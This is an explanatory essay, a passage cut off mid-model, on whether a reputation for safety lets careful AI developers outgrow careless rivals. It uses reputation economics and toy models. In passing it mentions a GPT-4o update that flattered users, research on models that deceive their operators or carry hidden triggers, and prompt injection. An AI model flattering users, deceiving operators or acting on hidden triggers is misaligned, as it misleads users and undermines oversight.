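# Whether a reputation for safety and reliability gives careful AI developers a growing advantage

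## How a good name could offset the cost of safety

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build large AI models and sell access to them. Each has to decide how much to spend on safety: on testing a model before release, blocking dangerous requests, protecting the model from thieves, or holding it back until the tests come out well. All of that takes money, computing power and time, and researchers often call this cost the alignment tax. A common worry is that competition punishes any company that pays it. There is also a more hopeful argument, which Anthropic in particular has made. Customers trust a careful developer more, so they buy more from it and recommend it to others, and its reputation ends up earning back what the safety work cost. (A careful developer here means one that spends more than its rivals on safety, or that delays or restricts its models for that reason.)

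Both arguments describe a feedback, in which a small difference between companies makes itself larger over time. They differ on which company gains.

### How a small cost grows

Suppose two developers each earn $100 million from their current model and put all their revenue into the next one, and every dollar spent on development brings in two dollars of sales. The careless developer doubles its revenue with each generation. The careful one spends a tenth of its money on safety work that adds nothing to sales, so it earns $180 million from the next model while its rival earns $200 million. It then has less to invest in the model after that, and this cost feedback widens the gap with each generation. If it keeps spending a tenth of its revenue on safety, after five generations it earns about $1.9 billion, 41 percent less than its rival's $3.2 billion.

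The numbers are invented, but developers do reinvest on a very large scale. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at 160 percent of its revenue in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Investors' money makes next year's model less dependent on this year's sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion still on hand, so losing a few contracts would hardly prevent the company from training models in the near term. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and most of that money will presumably have to come from customers.

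Safety has costs beyond direct spending. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) included the lost advantage of being first to market, limits on performance (such as a speed cap on a self-driving car), and lost revenue from products that a company declines to build. They warned that later sales might never make up for these costs. They also conceded that being first is sometimes worth little, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. In those cases, a delay for safety testing costs less.

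Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo judged in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It also improved Anthropic's reputation with many people in the AI safety community, who took it as a sign that the company would put safety before money. But a good reputation among people who worry about AI risk doesn't show that purchasing managers noticed.

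### How a good name grows

The trust feedback works only if purchasing managers notice a developer's good conduct. The developer first has to behave well visibly, by releasing models that give steady answers, publishing test results and admitting faults. Over months or years this conduct becomes a record. If an insurer wants a model to draft letters to its policyholders, its purchasing, security and legal staff consult that record when they decide whether to approve the developer as a supplier. In Anthropic's sales brochure *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an executive at nCino, which makes banking software, says that one of the company's first questions to each provider was about its trust and security policy. VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's 153-page system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how the company tested the model, makes possible procurement conversations that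 OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5 does not.

Once the insurer has approved the model, its other departments can adopt it with less review. Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose engineering director praised Anthropic's attention to security, gave Claude to 2,500 developers. Wider use adds to the model's track record, because many more people see each day whether it works, and the next insurer can ask this one how it has performed. The added revenue pays for a better model and more safety work, and both help with the next sale.

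Any of these steps can fail. Good conduct adds nothing to a developer's record if nobody sees it. Approval gives a developer little advantage if every rival passes the same review. Wider use also gives a model more chances to fail in public, and those failures damage the developer's record. A sale doesn't prove that the customer bought because of trust. The nCino executive, for example, credited Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance as well as its safety.

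Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns, which Arthur (1996), in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, defined as "the tendency for that which is ahead to get farther ahead". In the market for personal computer operating systems in the 1980s, each new user of Microsoft's DOS gave programmers more reason to write software for it, which brought in more users. In coffee growing, by contrast, a plantation that expands must eventually plant on worse land, which raises its costs, so many growers end up sharing the market. An earlier paper by Arthur, quoted in Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009), describes something close to the trust feedback. As more people adopt a technology, they gain more experience with it and it improves, so it appeals to still more people.

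An advantage can last for years without increasing returns. Suppose trust brings the careful developer in the example a constant 5 percent more revenue per dollar of development spending in every generation. Now suppose instead that the gain starts at zero and rises by five percentage points with each generation, because each model adds to its record. The table gives the careful developer's revenue as a percentage of its rival's.

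| Gain from trust | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 | 53 |
| Constant, 5% | 95 | 89 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 71 |
| Growing, from 0% to 25% | 90 | 85 | 84 | 87 | 94 | 106 |

The constant gain slows the decline but never reverses it. The growing gain is smaller at first, but it puts the careful developer ahead by the sixth generation if the company survives that long. A larger constant gain of 12 percent would have been enough from the start, because the developer needs only about 11 percent to keep level. A growing gain may also stop growing, for instance once most large buyers have approved the supplier.

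Increasing returns can also favor careless developers. Arthur stressed that the winning product need not be the best one. DOS won even though computer professionals derided it. Customers who have trained their staff on one product are slow to leave it, and a newcomer often has to be two or three times better in some respect to displace it. A developer that skips its tests and reaches the market first can benefit from these barriers. A careful rival's reputation then has to make up for that head start as well as the cost of safety.

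### What buyers trust a developer to do

So far, "trust" has meant several things. One is service reliability, which means the product stays available and behaves predictably in ordinary use. Customers can judge this within weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter users, and VentureBeat reports that companies with standardized workflows found the episode disruptive. Another is data security and legal compliance, which covers who can see the customer's data, where the developer processes it, and whether using the product could lead to a fine. Contracts and audits give buyers some control over these risks.

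Catastrophic safety, meaning how unlikely a developer's models are to cause very large harm, is much harder for a buyer to see. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling such risks, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the scale. Even a developer may not know how safe its own model is in this sense, and an insurer's purchasing department is unlikely to know better. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and results from a long laboratory trial remained ambiguous.

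People may also trust a developer because it refuses certain uses on principle, such as building facial recognition that could undermine civil liberties. Such a refusal is easy to see and admire, but it is weak evidence that the developer's software works or that it guards its models well.

A buyer can reward any one of these and ignore the rest. The insurer has good reason to care whether a model invents policy terms, or where policyholders' records go. Safeguards that stop a terrorist from using the same model to make a pathogen don't improve the insurer's letters, and nearly all the victims of such an attack would be people who had no part in the purchase. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reported on a survey of 820 decision makers from the first half of 2026, in which 55 percent named reliability and invented answers as their top difficulty in adopting generative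 AI, and 53 percent pointed to privacy and security. VentureBeat advises business buyers to ask about the stability of releases, the choice of cloud platforms, compliance documents, support staff and control of data, but does not list catastrophic risk.

Consumers can be just as selective. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the main change was that the company no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. Within about a week Claude topped Apple's download charts. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) suggests this was because the company had stood up to the Pentagon. Downloads are a weak sign of what people will pay for, but the public seems to have rewarded Anthropic's refusal just after the company had loosened a promise about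 catastrophic risks.

### Where the claim came from

The idea that buyers reward safe products predates the AI industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied it to AI in 2019. If buyers can tell how safe a product is and prefer the safer one, they will avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has reason to protect its name. Askell and colleagues doubted that these incentives would be enough. Customers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, and they face similar trouble with complex AI models. They could wait for failures to reveal which developers are careless, but some failures may be irreversible. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so it may give too little weight to the largest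 disasters.

Competition makes these weaknesses worse. When one developer cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have reason to cut theirs, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. Drug companies are also in a hurry, but they do not race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive for drug companies.

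Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, took a more optimistic line. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an early version of the argument in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from March 2022. He said that without the simplest safety work, models do not even perform the task their makers intend, and that a medical model that gives a wrong diagnosis is both harmful and unusable. This is hard to dispute as a point about service reliability, but it does not apply to rare disasters, because a model remains usable until one happens. In the same interview, Amodei also described AI as unusually fraught with market externalities, meaning costs that fall on outsiders.

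By September 2023, Anthropic was using the phrase "race to the top". When it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy that month, it explained that a developer under such a policy would have to solve safety problems before training more powerful models. If the other leading labs adopted the same rule, competition would push all of them to do safety work. The introduction to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* expressed a related hope that companies and countries would build on one another's frameworks. Neither idea requires customers to pay more for safety.

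Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, made the separate commercial claim most plainly when he told Perrigo in 2024 that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, made a similar case to *Wired* in late 2025, and Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* relays the remark that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how much more anyone would pay for a safer product, or which kind of safety they would pay for. In its sales brochure, Anthropic doesn't distinguish between kinds of safety. The brochure begins with research on models that deceive their operators or switch to harmful behavior at a hidden trigger. Anthropic then promises businesses "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". One of its examples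 is DoorDash, the delivery company, which used Claude to build a customer contact center in eight weeks. DoorDash valued Claude's resistance to false answers, abusive language and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model reads), which are all useful qualities that a customer can notice.

The commercial claim is also in tension with the race to the top. A developer earns extra revenue from safety only while buyers think it is safer than its rivals. That revenue shrinks if the rivals catch up, though the public is better off. If they don't, the careful developer may prosper while others keep releasing dangerous models. The essay *Don’t rely on a race to the top* makes this second point, arguing that angry customers can force a company to repair an untrustworthy model, but pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely.

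Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether the trust feedback is strong enough for the revenue from a good reputation, after years of reinvestment, to match or exceed the cost of safety. The second is whether the feedback rewards the right kind of safety. Buyers might pay well for reliable software and secure data, and a developer could make a lot of money by supplying both without spending more on preventing a catastrophe.

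## What economic theory says about reputation and quality

A developer that has won its customers' trust can exploit it. It can skip half its safety tests, charge the same price and keep the savings, because an insurer that uses its model to draft letters sees the letters but not the testing. Economists have long studied this temptation in markets for ordinary goods, such as hamburgers and washing machines, whose quality buyers discover only after they have paid. Their models show how profitable a good reputation must be to keep a seller careful, and under what conditions a reputation grows or only repays the cost of building it.

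### Why a good name needs a price premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what makes a seller keep a promise that no court will enforce. They assumed that buyers share everything they learn, so a seller that cheats one customer loses the trust of all of them. Losing that trust doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A seller that earns no profit on careful work loses nothing when its customers leave, so it gains by cheating them. Buyers who understand this won't believe its promises.

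Buyers can keep sellers from cheating on quality by paying them more than cost. A seller that cheats risks losing this price premium, which Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money". They traced the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

To derive the size of the premium, suppose a developer sells one unit of its service each year at a price p. The unit costs H to produce with proper safety work and L without it. The interest rate is r. The detection probability, d, is the chance that buyers discover a seller's carelessness in a given year, after which they never pay that seller the premium again.

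By skipping the safety work for one year, the developer saves H − L. With probability d, it then loses the premium, p − H, in every later year. That lost income is worth (p − H)/r today, just as $10 a year forever is worth $100 when the interest rate is 10 percent. The developer therefore stays careful only if

d × (p − H)/r ≥ H − L,

which means that the premium must satisfy

p − H ≥ r(H − L)/d.

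Planning to be careless for longer doesn't change the condition, because each further year offers the same saving at the same risk.

Suppose safety work adds 10 to the cost of each unit and the interest rate is 10 percent. The table shows how the premium depends on the detection probability.

| Detection probability per year | Average time until buyers find out | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 1 |
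| 20% | 5 years | 5 |
| 10% | 10 years | 10 |
| 2% | 50 years | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1,000 |

If careful production costs 100 per unit, the developer can charge 101 when buyers always notice carelessness, but the price has to be 150 when they notice it only once in 50 years.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), a working paper that became a 1983 journal article, derived the same premium for a market with many levels of quality. The basic version assumes that buyers always learn the quality of the last product, which gives a premium of r(H − L). In an extension, buyers sometimes fail to observe the quality, and the premium rises as in the formula above. Shapiro gave a product's safety features as an example of something buyers may not detect even after purchase. The premium also rises when customers are forgiving, because a seller whose reputation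 falls slowly can profit from it for longer.

How long buyers take to discover carelessness also matters. If they always discover it but take ten years, the developer can collect ten years of savings first, and the premium in the example then has to be about 16. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, made the general point that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag.

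### Rare and hidden failures

These conditions are favorable for service reliability. Customers soon notice failures, and many can leave quickly because they pay for AI models by the request. A modest premium should be enough to keep a developer careful about reliability.

Catastrophic safety is near the bottom of the table. A developer could guard its models badly for decades without any terrorist or thief taking advantage, and its customers would see nothing wrong. With a detection probability of 2 percent, the careful product has to sell for 60 more than the careless one, although the safety work costs only 10. Klein and Leffler recognized that buyers may refuse to pay such a price and settle for the cheap product, as the insurer probably would. Careless products can then take over the market even if society would gain more than 10 from the safety work.

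People pay for quality they can't check when they care about the possible victim. Klein and Leffler cited the market for aspirin, where generic brands had 7 percent of ordinary sales but only 1 percent of sales for children. Parents who thought all aspirin was alike apparently still bought the famous brand for their children. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the company that chose the AI supplier, so this motive to pay for safety would probably be weaker.

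However, buyers might also learn of a developer's carelessness from an audit, a leak by an employee or a near miss, so the detection probability can be higher than the chance of a disaster. If inspectors exposed a careless developer in half of all years, the premium in the example would fall from 50 to 2. That would require inspectors who can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Anthropic's trouble in interpreting its own tests of dangerous biological knowledge suggests that this is still hard in the areas that matter most.

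Growth is one of several other features of the AI industry that should make reputation more powerful. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm with rising sales needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. If sales in the example grow by 5 percent a year, the premium at 2 percent detection falls from 50 to about 24. AI developers have been growing much faster than that. But a developer that expects a rival to overtake it next year will value its later sales less, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

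Costs that a firm can't recover also help, because they work like collateral. Klein and Leffler had in mind ornate shop signs and specialized machines, but also mentioned long-term contracts with suppliers. By this reasoning, Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, should make the company afraid of losing customers, since it would still owe the money. It could resell some of the computing power, though, and careless rivals have signed large contracts as well. A company with many products also has more to lose if customers punish it by avoiding all of them. That would favor Google over a developer that sells little besides its models, but only if people angry about a chatbot also stopped using Google's search engine.

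All of this increases how much a developer loses if buyers find out it was careless, but doesn't make them more likely to find out. If the loss doubles and the chance of being found out halves, the developer has the same incentive to be careful as before.

A high price can also make cheating more attractive, because a cheating seller collects it on every unit it can produce. Klein and Leffler showed that a premium large enough to deter cheating usually still exists. At an interest rate of 5 percent, one exists unless a cheating seller would increase its output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise sell. Their example of a good for which reputation fails to deter cheating was money, because an issuer can print more of it at almost no cost. Most software can also be copied at almost no cost. AI models are a less extreme case because each request uses computing power, so a careless developer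 can't expand its sales immediately.

### Who keeps the premium

In Shapiro's model, the premium is a return on an earlier investment, not extra profit that a careful developer can invest in its next model. A new firm has no reputation, so buyers pay it no more than they would pay a careless one. If it does careful work anyway, it loses 10 on its first unit. It then earns a premium of 1 in every later year, which is a return of 10 percent. That equals the interest rate, so over its whole life the careful firm does no better than a careless one.

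The investment becomes much less appealing when quality is hard to see. Suppose buyers have a 2 percent chance each year of recognizing a careful newcomer, the same as their chance of recognizing a careless seller. The newcomer then loses 10 a year for an average of 50 years before it can charge the premium of 50. The investment still breaks even in theory, but few investors would wait that long. A startup would have almost no commercial reason to build a reputation for preventing catastrophes, so a developer that already has one would face little competition from new careful firms.

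In Klein and Leffler's model, rivals can't simply undercut a trusted seller, because buyers know what careful production costs and take a price that is too low as evidence of carelessness. Firms instead compete for the premium by spending on things like advertising and expensive premises, until these costs have used up the profit. This spending is partly useful, because it shows customers that the firm expects to be around long enough to earn it back, but it leaves the careful firm with no surplus to reinvest.

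In both models, a good reputation can cover the cost of safety, but it does not increase the careful developer's lead each year. The lead would grow only if the reputation brought in more business as it aged.

### When a reputation grows

Fishman and Rob (2005), in *Is Bigger Better?*, added word of mouth. In their model, each firm decides every period how much to invest in quality. More investment makes a good product more likely but never certain. Customers learn the quality by using the product, and some tell a new buyer which firm they used and how long it has gone without a bad product. The new buyer follows the recommendation if the record is long enough, and otherwise tries a firm at random.

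Once a firm's record passes that point, its customer base starts to grow. Suppose 100 buyers find the firm by chance each period, and 80 percent of its existing customers send it someone new. The firm has 100 customers at first, then 180, 244 and 295. A single bad product takes it back to 100, and it must rebuild its record before recommendations help again. An older firm therefore has more to lose, so it invests more in quality, which makes its next success more likely. It can also charge more. This closely resembles the feedback from trust that AI developers hope for.

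Each customer brings in fewer than one successor on average, so growth levels off and the firm in this example never has more than 500 customers. In the earlier example of two AI developers, the careful one would overtake its rival only if this ceiling were high enough to outweigh the cost of safety.

Fishman and Rob also found a second possible outcome, in which no firm invests in quality. If buyers ignore firms' records, a firm gains nothing from a good one, so no firm tries to build one and buyers are right to ignore records. This outcome disappears if making a good product once makes it easier to do so again. AI developers may well benefit from that kind of experience, since a company can reuse a skilled testing team and good tools on its next model.

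Some evidence from online auctions fits the model. Fishman and Rob cited Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay, where sellers received negative reviews about twice as often after their first one. Sellers might stop trying after losing their good name, but the pattern might also come from sellers who were always bad.

The model depends on customers knowing what they bought. An insurer can tell another insurer how often Claude was unavailable last year, but not how well Anthropic would have stopped a thief from copying Claude. Word of mouth might still spread a general belief that Anthropic is a safe company, but it would be very weak evidence that the belief was true.

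Recommendations work even less well if buyers see only what others have chosen. *Endogenous Quality in Social Learning* (Lukyanov, Shamruk and Logina, 2025) models buyers who know the history of purchases and have some private information about quality, but never learn how earlier purchases turned out. The seller invests most in quality when its reputation is moderate. If its reputation becomes so good that everyone buys regardless of their private information, later buyers learn nothing from further purchases, and the seller stops investing. An AI developer could be in this position if companies chose it mainly because their competitors had.

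### Good news and bad news

Reputation can strengthen or weaken a firm's motive to be careful, depending on which events buyers learn from. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009; published in *Econometrica* in 2013) models a firm whose product is either good or bad. Buyers can't observe the product's quality or the firm's spending on it. The firm's reputation is the probability buyers assign to the product being good, which also sets the price. Quality lasts until a change in technology makes the product obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines whether the next product is good.

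A lead in reputation doesn't last if buyers learn only from breakthroughs that require a good product, such as a successful drug trial. A breakthrough raises a firm's reputation to its maximum, so an unknown firm gains a great deal from one, while a firm that everyone already trusts gains almost nothing. Firms with poor reputations therefore invest, and firms with excellent ones stop investing until their reputations have declined enough to make it worthwhile again.

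The result reverses if buyers learn only from breakdowns, such as an exploding battery, that only a bad product can suffer. A breakdown destroys the firm's reputation, so the most trusted firm has the most to lose and invests the most. A firm whose reputation is below some threshold stops investing. Buyers expect this and trust the firm even less, which gives it even less reason to invest.

Early luck can then have lasting effects. Two firms may start with identical bad products and reputations just above the threshold. One has a breakdown in its first month, loses its customers' trust and never recovers. The other happens to avoid a breakdown until its investment produces a good product, and its reputation keeps rising. The threshold depends partly on what buyers expect, since Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found a range of thresholds that could be self-sustaining. When a firm can have both breakthroughs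 and breakdowns, the more frequent of the two determines which pattern holds.

AI outages resemble the bad-news case, because customers notice when a service fails but rarely give it credit for working normally. A developer known for reliability therefore has much to lose. The match isn't exact, since even careful developers have outages. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that when failures are only imperfect evidence of low quality and investment costs little, firms with low and middling reputations invest, while those with nearly perfect reputations don't, because buyers who are almost certain that a firm is good will attribute one failure to chance. The better an outage distinguishes careless developers from careful ones, the closer a developer's reputation must be to perfect before it can stop investing. Outages should therefore keep most developers working on reliability, but they may not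 give the early leader a permanent advantage.

A catastrophe is also bad news, but it may be too rare to influence a developer's decisions beforehand. In the breakdown model, a firm invests only if a bad product would fail often enough. Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent, technology makes products obsolete about once a year, and care costs a tenth of the price of a fully trusted product. If a bad product would then break down less often than about once in 81 years, no reputation is valuable enough to keep the firm careful. The simpler premium formula gives a similar limit of about 90 years. A careless developer that goes 20 years without a disaster would have the same record as a careful one, and customers would trust it just as much.

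Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn showed that firms can invest less in quality when customers who had learned about it only from breakdowns also start to receive good news, if the good news is frequent and quality changes quickly. A firm worries less about a breakdown when a later breakthrough can restore its reputation. AI developers replace their models often, and an impressive release might bring customers back soon after a safety failure.

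*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) studies firms that leave the market if they go too long without a breakthrough. Their investment in quality first rises and then falls as the time since the last breakthrough grows. If safety work delays a careful developer's next successful AI model for long enough, its reputation may fade before demand from careful customers can keep it in business.

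### When developers share a reputation

In these models, customers know which firm to blame. In practice, they sometimes blame the whole industry, which then has a collective reputation. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm loses future sales. Suppose there are five AI developers, and when one fails, all five lose the same amount of business. A careless developer then bears only a fifth of the loss it causes, so the premium needed to keep developers careful is five times as large. With a detection probability of 2 percent, that is 250 instead of 50.

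Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) analyzes how a group's reputation affects its members when their individual records are only partly visible. Buyers who know a little about a firm will judge it partly by its group's reputation. If they expect bad conduct from the whole group, good conduct earns each member less, so fewer members behave well. A bad reputation can therefore persist after the people who caused it have gone. Tirole applied the theory to corruption as well as to product quality.

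Firms can also benefit from sharing a brand. *The Economics of Collective Brands* considers firms so small that buyers know almost nothing about any one of them. A common brand gives buyers a larger record to judge, although each firm is then tempted to spend less on quality and rely on the others. The leading AI developers are already famous, so they need a common brand less. Even their combined record on catastrophes would be short, and buyers would learn more from it about the danger of the technology than about which company was handling it well.

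A major disaster might destroy trust in every developer at once. Suppose a careful developer has four careless rivals, each with a 2 percent chance per year of causing such a disaster. The careful developer then has almost an 8 percent chance each year of losing its premium because of a rival. This gives it less reason to protect the premium, and the amount needed to keep it careful rises from 50 to about 96. It also gains a reason to want its rivals to be careful, so it might support common rules or share its safety research. But each rival would still prefer that the others pay for the safety work.

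### Failures that leave no next sale

The threat of losing customers keeps a firm careful only if it expects future sales. Klein and Leffler considered a firm whose final period of business everyone knows in advance. No price premium can keep it careful in that period because it has "no future sales to lose". Buyers expect this and refuse to pay extra. The firm then has no premium to lose by being careless in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The premium can still work if everyone knows that the firm will close someday but nobody knows when.

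Concern for reputation could fail to make an AI developer careful in two situations. First, the developer might believe that its next model will settle the competition for good, and so treat the release as the final period of competition. Second, a catastrophe might be severe enough to destroy the market. No customers would be left to switch to a rival, so the risk of losing them would add nothing to the developer's reasons for preventing the catastrophe.

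A developer that destroys its own market loses its future profits, which gives it some reason to be careful, but far too little. Suppose a company expects future profits worth $500 billion, and skipping its safety work adds a 0.1 percent chance per year of a disaster that would wipe them out. Avoiding that risk is worth $500 million a year to its owners. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm to everyone is $100 billion a year, 200 times as much. Dangerous rivals reduce the incentive further, because a company that expects someone else to cause the disaster has fewer future profits to protect.

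Most of the catastrophes that developers plan for are smaller than this. An attack that killed thousands of people, the scale that Anthropic used in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, would still leave many customers, who would probably avoid the company responsible. The problem in such cases is that the probability of detection is low and the penalty comes after the deaths.

Klein and Leffler did not expect reputation to always be the best way to assure quality. They thought a contract with legal penalties might cost less when an outsider can measure quality cheaply. They suggested that government standards might do better when contracts are hard to write and the necessary premium is large, conditions that fit protection against catastrophic AI harm well.

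Standards can also make reputation work better. In Shapiro's model, a minimum standard removes the cheapest and worst products from the market, so a trusted seller saves less by cheating. If the saving in the earlier example falls from 10 to 4, the premium at 2 percent detection falls from 50 to 20. Some buyers lose access to cheap products they would have preferred, but Shapiro found that the best standard still excludes some of these products. Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordoñez (2011), in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, reached a compatible result for firms that make a costly investment in quality before they start selling. No firm invests if buyers never learn about the investment, but some do if buyers learn gradually, and simple regulation can increase the number.

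Regulators face some of the same problems as customers. Klein and Leffler pointed out that regulators have to define good performance in advance, and that a firm may not take the rules seriously unless it has a valuable income or a deposit to lose. A regulator has an advantage over the insurer because it can demand to see a developer's safeguards before anything has gone wrong.

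## Models of trust and cost working against each other

Most models of reputation are about whether a trusted seller earns enough to stay honest. Timing also matters for an AI developer, because it pays for safety work from the first day but may wait years for customers to trust it. Meanwhile, a rival that spends less on safety can invest more in its next AI model. A small mathematical model that includes both the slow growth of trust and the rival's extra investment shows how far the wait can set the careful developer back. Its numbers are invented, so it can show what the outcome depends on but not which developer will win.

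### Two feedbacks in one equation

Let x be the natural logarithm of the careful developer's revenue divided by its rival's. If the two earn the same, x is 0, and if the careful developer earns 10 percent less, x is about −0.1. In each period, perhaps one generation of models, x changes to

(1 + k)x − c + u.

Here k is the cost feedback, which widens any existing gap by a fraction k per period, so it favors the careful developer once that developer is ahead. The safety cost, c, lowers x in every period, and the gain from trust, u, raises it. This gain starts at zero and closes a fraction b of its distance to a ceiling B each period. If B is 0.05 and b is 0.2, the gain is 0 in the first period, 0.01 in the second and 0.018 in the third.

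Suppose the two developers start with equal revenue. It might seem that the careful one must win if B is larger than c, since trust will eventually bring in more than safety costs. But early losses have more time to grow. Comparing gains and losses from different periods therefore requires a weight of 1/(1 + k)^n for period n. With these weights, the safety costs of all periods add up to c/k. The gain from trust in period n is B(1 − (1 − b)^(n − 1)), and these gains add up to B/k − B/(k + b), which equals bB/(k(k + b)). The careful developer eventually pulls ahead only if the gains exceed the costs. Multiplying both by k gives the condition

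bB/(k + b) > c.

The left side is an average of the gain from trust, weighted toward early periods. The faster trust grows, the closer this average comes to the ceiling B.

Now let k be 0.1, c be 0.03 and B be 0.05. The table gives the careful developer's revenue as a percentage of its rival's.

| Growth of trust | After 5 periods | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 83 | 62 | 39 | 18 | 5 |
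| Slow (b = 0.1) | 88 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 48 |
| Fast (b = 0.2) | 91 | 91 | 95 | 103 | 118 |

When trust grows fast, the left side of the condition is 0.033, just above the safety cost. The careful developer falls about 10 percent behind by the eighth period and catches up in the nineteenth. When trust grows slowly, the left side is only 0.025, and the developer falls behind and never catches up. Its gain from trust exceeds the cost of safety after nine periods, but by then it earns 20 percent less than its rival. At that point the cost feedback widens the gap by 0.022 per period, while trust can contribute at most 0.02 beyond the cost of safety.

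The result depends heavily on k. In the earlier example of two developers that reinvest all their revenue, each dollar of development earned the same return whatever the developer's size. This means k is zero, and the careful developer wins in the long run whenever B exceeds c. Halving k to 0.05 is enough for the developer whose customers are slow to trust it to recover. Money from investors also lowers k, so Anthropic's cash reserves may matter as much as its reputation. If latecomers can cheaply copy the leader's research, gaps may shrink on their own.

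### Incidents, head starts and imitation

Careful developers also have failures. Suppose that in each period there is a chance q of an incident that resets trust to zero. On average, the careful developer then pulls ahead only if

(1 − q)bB/(k + b + q − qb) > c.

With fast-growing trust and a 5 percent chance of an incident per period, the left side falls from 0.033 to 0.028, which is no longer enough. The highest chance of an incident that still leaves it large enough is just under 3 percent per period, or about one incident in 34 periods.

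Outcomes vary widely around the average because of luck. A single incident from the second period to the sixteenth leaves the developer permanently behind, but it can survive a later one. If the chance of an incident is 5 percent per period, the developer has a 46 percent chance of getting through those 15 periods without one. Two equally careful developers could therefore end up with very different revenues, much as in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model of breakdowns.

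A small head start can decide the outcome too. The developer whose trust grows slowly would win if it began with just over 5 percent more revenue than its rival, and the one whose trust grows quickly would lose if it began more than about 3 percent behind. Real markets are surely less sensitive, because k would not stay constant forever. But the example shows why a delay for safety testing hurts a developer most early on, before it has a record that could make up for the delay.

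A rival's incidents help the careful developer if customers know whom to blame. If the careless developer also has a 5 percent chance of an incident each period, and each incident raises x by 0.1, the left side of the condition rises by 0.005, back to 0.033, and the careful developer wins on average. If customers instead blame the whole industry, an incident at either company resets the careful developer's trust, and the left side is only 0.024.

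The effect of imitation depends on what the rival copies. If the rival starts doing the same safety work and earns the same trust, both c and u disappear from the equation, and whichever developer is ahead at that moment stays ahead. If this happens after ten periods, the careful developer is still 9 percent behind and falls 22 percent behind over the next ten.

Alternatively, the rival might copy only what customers can see, for example by publishing similar policies and test reports without doing the work behind them. The careful developer then loses its advantage in trust but still pays for safety. It keeps its lead only if it already earns at least 35 percent more than its rival, and reaching that point takes 29 periods even when trust grows fast. Safety work is therefore a poor basis for a commercial advantage if outsiders can't tell whether it was done.

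### Races for a single prize

The small model takes the growth of trust as given. Researchers have also built games in which developers choose whether to be safe and, in some cases, users choose whether to trust them. Most of these games use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who earn more and occasionally try something at random, rather than calculating their best strategy. A solution describes which behavior spreads.

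Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled a race between developers. In each round, two developers choose to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and is, in their main example, 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. If buyers never notice unsafe work, a developer earns the following in a round:

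| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The first developer to finish the race also wins a prize of 10,000, which two developers share if they finish together. But a developer that always works unsafely runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

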